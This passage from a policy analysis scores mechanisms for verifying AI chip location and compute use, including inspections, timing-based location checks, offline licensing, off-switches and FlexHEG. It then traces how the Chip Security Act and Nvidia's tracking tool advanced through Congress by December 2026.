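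Inspection and the location check get the same score for effectiveness because the check's timing measurements are less precise than an inspection but run continuously, while inspections are occasional. Inspection scores higher on tampering because a smuggler who has to show working chips needs real ones, whereas nobody has published a test of the location software against an owner trying to defeat it. Inspection scores lower on coverage because the Bureau of Industry and Security has few inspectors.

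The location check gets 4 for cost because it would cost roughly $10 per chip. It gets only 2 for trust because Nvidia would run the servers and might be slow to report a customer. Offline licensing gets 3 for trust because the government doing the scoring would also sign the licences. FlexHEG gets 2 for speed, but that score is little more than a placeholder. Its range covers the whole scale because nobody has measured a guarantee processor.

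Inspection and the location check both rate higher than doing nothing, even if every one of their scores falls to the bottom of its range. Inspection would then get 1.85 and the location check 1.95. Numbering the levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 also leaves the order of the three options unchanged.

The order of the two leading options is much less stable:

- Moving six percentage points of weight from coverage to tampering puts inspection ahead.
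- If an outside test showed that a smuggler could defeat the location check for under $100 a chip, its score would fall to 2.65, and it would fail the minimum requirement.
- If level 4 for cost meant under $5 instead of under $30, the location check would drop to 3 on that criterion and the two would tie at 2.75.

In the supplement's own example, a modest change of weights changes which option ranks first. Option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5 under the original weights but trails by 82.5 to 83 under the new ones. The example also appears to contain an error, since C's score on one criterion is 40 in an earlier table and 80 in the later ones. Using 40 would keep A first under both sets of weights, so a mistyped score can affect the ranking as much as a disputed weight, and both need checking.

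Another option is to leave cost out while setting scores and weights, then compare it with benefit, as the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* does. Without cost, inspection and the location check tie at 2.45 points out of a possible 3.6, so the location check's whole lead came from its lower cost. This is a clearer finding than the combined totals of 2.85 and 2.75, and it agrees with CSET's conclusion that timing is the more cost-effective of the two best methods.

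### Replacing the scores with quantities

The Green Book supplement allows this kind of scoring only for cutting down a long list. Analysts must then compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. With two options left, such an analysis is possible here, though its inputs are still assumptions.

Suppose smugglers divert 5,000 of 100,000 exported chips, taking the same number from each of 200 sites. At $20,000 a visit, $1 million pays for inspections of 50 sites, which are missing 1,250 chips in total. If inspectors notice 80% of the missing chips, they find 1,000, at a cost of $1,000 per chip found. Under the earlier assumptions, the location check costs $650,000 a year, including following up on alerts. If it covers 40% of the diverted chips and detects half of those, it also finds 1,000, at $650 per chip found.

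The location check stays cheaper per chip found as long as it exposes at least 33% of the diverted chips it covers. An outside team could measure the actual share by testing the check with its own enrolled chips. That would be more informative than debating whether the check's tampering score should be 2 or 3, because neither score corresponds to a detection rate.

### Verifying a treaty between rival states

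Some levels need new definitions for the treaty. For effectiveness, level 4 means the option shows whether a training run exceeded the limit, and level 1 means it reveals nothing about computation. For tampering, level 4 means an attack on enough chips to matter would almost certainly be found, and level 1 means it would probably go unnoticed. Coverage is the share of both states' AI computing power that the option reaches after eight years. If the two states would rate an option differently on trust or privacy, the table gives the lower score, because either state could refuse to sign.

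| Criterion | Weight | Doing nothing | Inspection alone | Location check | Offline licensing | Off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 25% | 1 | 2 (1–3) | 1 | 2 (1–2) | 2 (1–2) | 4 (2–4) |
| Tampering | 30% | 1 | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–3) | 1 | 2 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) |
| Coverage | 10% | 1 | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–3) | 3 (1–3) | 2 (1–3) | 3 (1–4) |
| Cost | 5% | 4 | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–4) | 2 (1–3) |
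| Trust | 15% | 4 | 3 (2–3) | 3 (2–3) | 2 (1–2) | 2 (1–2) | 3 (1–3) |
| Privacy | 10% | 4 | 2 (1–2) | 2 (1–3) | 3 (3–4) | 4 | 3 (1–3) |
| Speed | 5% | 4 | 4 (3–4) | 4 (3–4) | 3 (2–4) | 3 (2–4) | 2 (1–4) |
| **Weighted score** | | **2.05** | **2.80** | 2.15 | 2.00 | **2.30** | **2.85** |
| Score with levels 1, 2, 4, 8 | | 3.45 | 3.90 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 2.80 | 4.20 |
| Meets the minimum? | | Baseline | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

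The location check now fails on effectiveness, because a chip's location does not show what the chip has computed. Offline licensing in firmware fails on tampering, because a state with its own chip laboratory and unlimited access to the machines could probably remove the licensing without leaving traces that a visitor would recognise.

The off-switch passes, but gets only 2 for effectiveness. Its licences can limit a chip's total work but don't show which training run the work belonged to, so a cheat can disguise a large run as several smaller ones. Ansari cites a RAND model in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could in theory be passed off as 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. FlexHEG gets 4 because its guarantee processor is meant to record how much computation went into a model without counting any of it twice. Nobody has shown that it can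 do this across a large cluster, so its range extends down to 2.

FlexHEG's coverage is just as uncertain. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a mechanism would have to work with all the different chips developers use and all the ways they connect them. Under this treaty, it would also have to work with the chips of two rival industries.

FlexHEG's lead of 0.05 over inspection is too small to be meaningful, since moving two percentage points of weight from effectiveness to tampering reverses the order. FlexHEG's total could be anywhere from 1.25 to 3.40 and inspection's from 1.80 to 3.05, and both ranges include the 2.05 scored by doing nothing. FlexHEG would also fail the minimum requirements if its rating for either tampering or trust were at the bottom of its range.

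Doing nothing scores surprisingly well in this table. With equal weights, it would tie with FlexHEG at 2.71, and when the levels are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8, it moves ahead of the off-switch. It gets four scores of 4 because a state that verifies nothing also reveals nothing, pays nothing and depends on nobody, which are real advantages but don't help verify a treaty. If two states found doing nothing at the top of their scorecard, it would be sensible to conclude that they preferred to have no verified treaty or had weighted the burdens too heavily.

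The weights also have to suit the decision being made. If US officials used the treaty's weights to choose a way of detecting diversion, inspection would score higher than the location check, 2.85 to 2.65, even though the scores on each criterion had not changed.

### When a new option changes the order of the old ones

Analysts often score options relative to the others on the list. In the Green Book supplement's procedure, the best option on each criterion gets 100, the worst gets 0 and the rest fall in between. Adding an option can then reverse the ranking of two others, even if nobody would choose the new one.

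Suppose mechanism A takes 12 months and costs $100 per chip, while B takes 24 months and costs $50. Time has 55% of the weight and cost has 45%. On each criterion, the best option scores 100, the worst scores 0, and any others are scaled proportionally in between. A scores 100 for time and 0 for cost, B scores the opposite, and A leads by 55 to 45. Now add mechanism C, which takes 72 months and costs $100. C is the slowest, so B's time score rises from 0 to 80. This raises B's total to 89, above A's unchanged 55, even though C itself scores 0.

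The old weights are now wrong because the difference between the best and worst times has grown from 12 months to 60, so time should count for more. If each month and each dollar keeps its original value, time's weight rises to 86% and A wins again, by about 86 to 83. Swing weighting therefore avoids the reversal only if the analysts repeat it whenever the list of options changes. Fixed levels like those used above also avoid it, because a new option doesn't change them.

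This matters because people keep proposing new designs. An advocate could, even unintentionally, help a favoured design by adding a hopeless one to the list.

### Rating mechanisms in combination

Both comparisons so far treat the options as alternatives, but a government can use several at once, as in Avellar and Grunewald's sequence of location checks and follow-up visits. Taking the better score in each column would overrate the combination, because it has the privacy exposure and the cost of both methods. For detecting diversion, a reasonable set of scores would be 2 for privacy, 4 for speed, and 3 for everything else. That gives a total of 3.00, more than either method gets alone.

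How much protection a second mechanism adds depends on whether the same trick defeats both. Suppose the timing check misses 40% of diversions and random visits miss 70%. If the failures are independent, 28% of diversions escape both. If all the diversions that escape the timing check also escape the visits, the figure is 40%, and the visits add nothing. If the failures overlap as little as possible, the figure is 10%. A dishonest employee who can both forge attestations and warn of visits would push the figure towards 40%.

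If inspectors visit only where the timing check has raised an alert, a smuggler who defeats the check will never be inspected. Some visits therefore have to be random, even though inspectors will find less per visit than when they follow up on alerts.

A mechanism that failed alone can also work when combined with another. Offline licensing couldn't detect a diversion because a front company could keep collecting licences. Ansari describes Brass and Aarne's idea of "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody can verify its location. A smuggler would then have to fake the location every time the licence ran out. But because this location check can disable chips, it would also attract the objections to kill switches, and it would need new scores for trust and speed.

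In the treaty, FlexHEG and inspection complement each other, which their close scores don't show. Inspectors have to check the chips for evidence of tampering, and they learn much more when the chips can prove what they have computed. If the pair scores 3 on tampering and 2 on privacy and keeps FlexHEG's other scores, it gets 3.05 overall. Inspectors could also start work years before the new chips arrive.

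Ansari proposes building governance in a similar order, from domestic rules to bilateral agreements to a multilateral treaty, with each layer supporting the next. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later treaty might use. The location check is a good candidate for such a test. It failed the treaty's minimum requirement because it can't measure computation, but a limit on training is hard to verify without knowing where the chips are.

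## How ratings have influenced which designs get promoted

Location verification is the best available test of whether ratings affect policy. Researchers described it in 2024 as cheap and nearly ready. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put a bill requiring it, or something equivalent, into the annual defence package. Ratings may have steered that decision, or smuggling scandals may have driven it and officials took whichever tool already worked. The evidence suggests the studies had some influence on which tool Congress chose and very little on when it acted.

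### From the 2024 studies to the bill

In 2024, CNAS concluded that widely used chips already had much of the functionality needed for on-chip governance. The same year, IAPS concluded that a timing-based location check would probably need no new hardware and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The earliest visible link between this research and Congress is Tim Fist, a co-author of the CNAS report. In spring 2025, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, was preparing a bill on chip smuggling. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* covered the plan and cited Fist on how reply times could show which country a chip was in. The article shows that journalists relied on one of the raters, but not that Foster did. Foster told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and as a former particle physicist who has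 designed chips, he was qualified to judge that for himself.

Eight House members from both parties introduced their version of the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, with the stated aim of addressing reports of smuggling to China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Transformer reports that the bill allowed 180 days for implementation, and that IAPS thought a location system might take as little as six months. The similarity is only weak evidence that the IAPS estimate influenced the bill, because 180 days is a common deadline in US legislation.

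In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on AI chips. "Existing" fits the raters' main argument, that the chips already had the needed features, but Foster had been making the same point. That month the Foundation for American Innovation called chip geolocation "low-cost, technologically feasible". Its main evidence was a demonstration on an H100 that a small team of software engineers had built in a few weeks. A working demonstration is easier to explain to a legislator than a rating, and probably more persuasive.

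Some of the research figures did reach the public debate. In Transformer's article, Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains the method, and the article also gives the institute's cost estimates, which had grown by then. It puts the firmware update alone at less than $1 million and adds the same 100 to 500 landmark servers that CSIS assumes. That is still cheap if it covers a million chips ($2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year), but it is several times the original estimate.

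The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays three reasons given by the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party: its own finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, two recent smuggling prosecutions, and the AI Action Plan. None of these is a rating study. The select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the bill matched the Action Plan, although the bill had come first. When official documents support each other like this, it is hard to tell where an idea started.

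The lack of citations is only weak evidence that the studies had no influence. Press releases rarely have footnotes, and a criminal case is more persuasive to voters than a think tank's table. Researchers often influence a bill by briefing staff, and those meetings usually leave no public record.

### Shared ideas in the amendment

The text of the law is better evidence. In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the bill's House sponsors, proposed adding a version of it to the defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server" among the acceptable mechanisms. "Landmark" is a technical term from research on locating computers over the internet, and IAPS used it for chips. Whoever drafted the clause had read that literature or consulted someone who had.

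Two other provisions resemble ideas in the studies. The amendment would have the Department of Commerce recommend looser export controls for some countries if the chips sent there had a security mechanism, much as CNAS proposed in 2024. It would also have the department estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, which is close to how O'Gara and colleagues define tamper resistance. But advocates of the bill had made similar arguments by then, so the drafters may not have taken either idea directly from a study.

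Policy proposals have also influenced which designs get rated. CSET rated several ways of locating a chip in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) because Congress was already considering the matter. The study explains its choice of subject by saying that location verification had become a key proposal for enforcing export controls. It recommends letting companies choose their own method at first and allowing BIS to require a particular one after a testing period. The amendment, published three months before the study, already let the department accept several methods and tighten the rules later.

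### Where the bill stood in December 2026

It is unclear whether the House ever voted on Huizenga's proposed amendment. The House Rules Committee allowed debate only on amendments it had listed. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to start debating its own.

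On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including the Chip Security Act in the final defence package, which was still under negotiation. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying Politico, describes the approval as Scott's first signal of support.

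The Act was therefore close to becoming law. Negotiators expected to release the final text within days, but both houses still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Its chances were good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the chip bills had changed very little, but the final wording could still differ from Huizenga's.

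### Pressure, lobbying and the choice of tool

Leaders approved three bills together: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the Match Act, which targets chipmaking equipment. Only the Chip Security Act depends on being able to verify a chip's location. A finding about location checks therefore can't explain why all three advanced at once, and they probably had a common political cause.

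The most likely cause is anger at Nvidia. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore under US criminal investigation for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Huang returned to his post 11 days later, but Foster said the episode had increased his colleagues' support for the bill.

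Lobbying also affected the timing, mostly by causing delays. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House backing, to remove another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence package. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The bill would only have given American buyers first refusal on chips, so nobody had to show that it was technically unworkable. A good feasibility rating wouldn't have protected the Chip Security Act from being blocked in the same way.

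Companies that sell tracking services have an interest in a legal requirement for tracking, but Eastland, Transformer and Infobae describe only companies resisting the bill. A small tracking company's lobbying for the bill might not make the news, so this explanation remains possible but unsupported.

Nvidia's decision also looks like a response to pressure. The company announced on Monday 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, three days before Huang testified in the Senate. CBS News reports that, in the same package, Nvidia promised to visit customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer. The Standard calls the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift and says the tracking requirement might ease some lawmakers' concerns.

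Pressure explains why Nvidia acted that week, but readiness is a much better explanation for why it chose a software tool that reports a chip's location. The tool already ran on more than 100,000 chips, whereas Nvidia couldn't have promised an embedded off-switch for the following month. Nvidia knew this about its own product, so the tool's readiness mattered even if nobody there had read a published rating of it.

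Foster's original plan had two parts, tracking chips and offline licensing, which would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Researchers had rated both as possible in firmware, but the bill kept only the tracking, so readiness does not seem to have decided the choice. The amendment includes a statement that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch.

Licensing was probably left out mainly because people feared kill switches, though it may also have been less technically ready. The location check had been demonstrated publicly on an H100. A licence check has to be harder to defeat, because it stops the chip and so gives the owner a much stronger reason to try. Several designs seem to have been rated technically feasible, and Congress then chose the one that provoked the least opposition.

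### The amendment as a scorecard

If Congress enacted Huizenga's June text, ratings would have legal force. The department would have to recommend mechanisms that detect diversion and smuggling effectively, are technically feasible and cost-effective, and ensure that the United States keeps its technological lead. It would then require a mechanism only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations". The committee's March version, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required one "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June text, any requirement would therefore depend on the department's own assessment.

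Two of the tests correspond to criteria used in this comparison. Cost-effectiveness covers cost, and technical feasibility covers part of time to deployment. The table shows where the amendment addresses each of the seven criteria, including the five that the tests omit.

| Criterion | In the four tests? | Elsewhere in the first stage | Second stage, from two years after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
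| Resistance to tampering | No | The rules may require companies to report signs of tampering | The department must assess it and estimate the cost of defeat at scale |
| Performance loss | No | No duty to require anything that hinders the chip | The department must analyse it |
| Cost | Yes | The department must analyse it | The department must analyse it for each method |
| Privacy | No | Consultation with privacy experts; flexibility where foreign privacy laws require it | The department must give priority to reducing confidentiality risks |
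| Trust | No | Conditions on which companies may vouch for their chips | Nothing specific |
| Retrofit | No | Applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred; no duty to require hardware changes | Much the same |
| Time to deployment | Partly | A requirement within one year | A stronger requirement within two years of an assessment |

The most serious omission is tampering. The text sets out a proper analysis of it only for the second stage, so the first requirement could take effect before anyone had estimated what it costs to defeat. A careful official would probably read the test as covering tampering anyway, since a check that smugglers can easily fake arguably doesn't detect smuggling "effectively".

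The duty to protect privacy is also weaker in the first stage than in the second. In the first stage the department only has to consult, and use the feedback to keep the mechanisms in line with good practice on security and privacy. In the second it "shall prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk". But companies would set up the servers, decide what data to collect and write the contracts in the first stage, and changing those arrangements two years later would be harder than getting them right at the start.

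The amendment also doesn't specify who should run the trusted landmark servers. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. Under Huizenga's text, Nvidia could presumably time its own chips' replies and report on its own customers.

The fourth test, technological leadership, matches none of the seven criteria and is the vaguest of the four. It could cover lost sales, slower chips or foreign buyers' distrust. Losing even one sale in a thousand could cost more than the location check itself, so an official who measured leadership by lost sales could reject a mechanism that easily passed the cost test.

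The amendment also counts leadership more than once. Leadership is one of the four tests, the department must consider it again when planning improvements, and an undue burden on US competitiveness is one of the grounds for waiving the requirements altogether. Scorecard designers try to avoid this kind of double counting. The department would have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before a waiver, but the amendment doesn't require an equally detailed analysis to justify the choice of a mechanism.

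A mechanism could also pass all four tests and still be weak in practice. The bill accepts "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training and calls the critique "not deeply researched", rightly argues that inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The bill neither forbids nor requires surprise visits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes timed signals as the toughest of the bill's options, so a chipmaker that wanted to do the minimum could choose an easier one.

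### What a one-year filter selects

The amendment gives the department one year from enactment to impose the first requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Read literally, this is stricter than requiring techniques to be feasible within a year. A technique that became feasible six months after enactment would not qualify for the first requirement, even though companies would have another six months before they had to comply.

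Few options pass such a filter. Inspections, company statements and software location checks do, because they already exist. Anything that needs a new chip fails, however well it would resist tampering, because a major change to a chip's architecture takes two or three years. As in the worked comparison, the filter excludes the off-switch and FlexHEG before their strengths are considered. Such a filter is reasonable when outside circumstances set the deadline. Here Congress would set it, and would in effect be choosing software by doing so.

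Companies have some control over which mechanisms count as feasible. Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers a few weeks before the bill's likely passage, giving officials a working example of the kind of mechanism they might require. If the department adopts it as the standard, Nvidia will have mostly set the rules despite being the largest company subject to them, and any rival without a similar tool will have to catch up.

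The deadline was 180 days in the version that Transformer described in 2025, but it had become a year by March 2026. Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry lengthened it, which is plausible but unproven. The drafters may instead have accepted that customers' equipment varies too much for a six-month rollout. Either way, they didn't adopt IAPS's most optimistic estimate.

If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the department's first assessment would be due in late July 2027, its proposed rules in late September, and the requirement by the end of the year. The first assessment of stronger mechanisms would follow by the end of 2028, and the department could act on it until the end of 2030. At the nine-month doubling rate, the world's installed AI computing power would grow sixteenfold between the first requirement and the end of 2030. Growth may well slow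 before then, but most of the chips in use in 2030 could still have been made without any stronger mechanism.

### Funding and the slower designs

FlexHEG and bandwidth limits both scored worse than location checks on readiness, FlexHEG because it lacks a prototype and bandwidth limits because developers are learning to train models over slower links. A grant could pay for a prototype of either one, and Ansari recommends public funding for FlexHEG. A prototype might make FlexHEG worth deploying, but developers could still get around even a perfectly engineered bandwidth limit.

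A readiness score partly measures how much has already been invested in a design. The H100 location demonstration took a small team a few weeks, so that idea moved from proposal to prototype with little investment. If a $10 million grant moved FlexHEG from "requires R&D" to "near-term", the design would rank higher without being any better, and the higher rank might attract the next grant. Funders would also have a reason to keep passing over unfunded designs, because their scores would stay low.

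Policymakers shouldn't use the same scorecard to choose next year's rule and to allocate research money. Low readiness counts against a design for the rule, which needs something ready, but low readiness combined with high potential effectiveness is a reason to fund research. Raters should also state how much money and time a design would need to reach the next readiness level, because "Requires R&D" could mean $2 million and a year or $500 million and a decade.

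The amendment would help slower designs a little, because the department's first report would have to identify research that could make the mechanisms more robust, along with incentives for doing it. But the amendment sets aside no money for that research. It also aims only to detect diverted or illegally accessed chips, while FlexHEG's main attraction is that it could verify limits on training. Leaving FlexHEG out of a smuggling bill is reasonable, provided nobody later treats the omission as a judgement that FlexHEG doesn't work.

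Raters' own interests can affect both kinds of decision. Somebody who has designed a software check will tend to treat urgency as most important, while somebody designing an enclosure will tend to emphasise determined attackers, and both can be sincere. People who look independent can also have financial ties. Transformer cites James Petrie, whom it describes as an expert at the Future of Life Institute, for the claim that Nvidia's chips already have the key that tracking needs. It also discloses that the institute donates to the organisation that publishes Transformer. Petrie's own design is the off-switch, so he had no obvious reason to favour location checks.

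The amendment would require the department to consult chip companies and outside experts but wouldn't make them declare their interests. Nvidia's interest is larger than any researcher's, since it sells the chips and would bear much of the cost. Requiring everyone consulted to disclose relevant funding, sales and designs would improve the assessment at almost no expense.

### First step or substitute

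The case for starting with a modest tool is strong. The Foundation for American Innovation concedes that software is easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. But it points out that the hardware would need significant further research, and that a smuggler stocking a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. The bill also accepts audits, so not everyone would have to rely on the same imperfect technology.

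An early requirement would also produce records and reports that later mechanisms need. Under the amendment, the department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and make companies report failed checks. Whoever ran a licensing scheme would need the same record to know whose licence to renew. The reports would show how owners try to cheat, which laboratory tests can only partly reveal.

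A modest tool may use up the political will for a stronger one. Senator Elizabeth Warren told reporters that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A timing check can do roughly that for an honest owner's connected chips, but it can't track a chip that a smuggler keeps offline. CSET says the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention. If lawmakers believe they have solved the problem, they may not return to it until another scandal. By then, companies will have invested in the software and have a reason to defend it.

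Whether the modest tool is worthwhile depends mainly on how long it delays the stronger one. Suppose smugglers divert 1,000 chips a year for ten years. A software check starts after one year and finds 40% of them, and a hardware mechanism starts after five years and finds 80%. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

| Policy | Chips found in ten years |
|---|---|
| Software only | 3,600 |
| Hardware only | 4,000 |
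| Software first, hardware on schedule | 5,600 |
| Software first, hardware four years late | 4,000 |

Starting with software finds the most chips if it doesn't delay the hardware. A four-year delay would eliminate its advantage over hardware alone. On these figures, starting with software would still be worthwhile if it delayed the hardware by a year or two, so critics of the software have to show that it would cause a long delay or that the hardware would never come.

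Foster's plans are the most direct evidence so far, and they count against the worry. He co-sponsored the location bill and, before it has passed, is already planning a stronger licensing bill for 2027, which would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before it connected. Foster's *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* presents location-proving circuitry, GPU licensing and secure digital identities as parts of one programme, so the licensing idea isn't an improvised reaction to the Nvidia scandal.

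The same history also gives the critics some support. Foster wanted both functions in 2025, but the one that can stop a chip has slipped to a separate bill at least a year and a half later. The location bill didn't necessarily cause that delay, because a combined bill might have failed completely. The separate bill is so far only a plan announced by one member of Congress, and it will face every objection to kill switches that the present bill was written to avoid. If the Act passes in its amended form, the department's first assessment will come sooner. It has to name directions for research, which will show whether officials are still interested in mechanisms that an owner can't simply remove.
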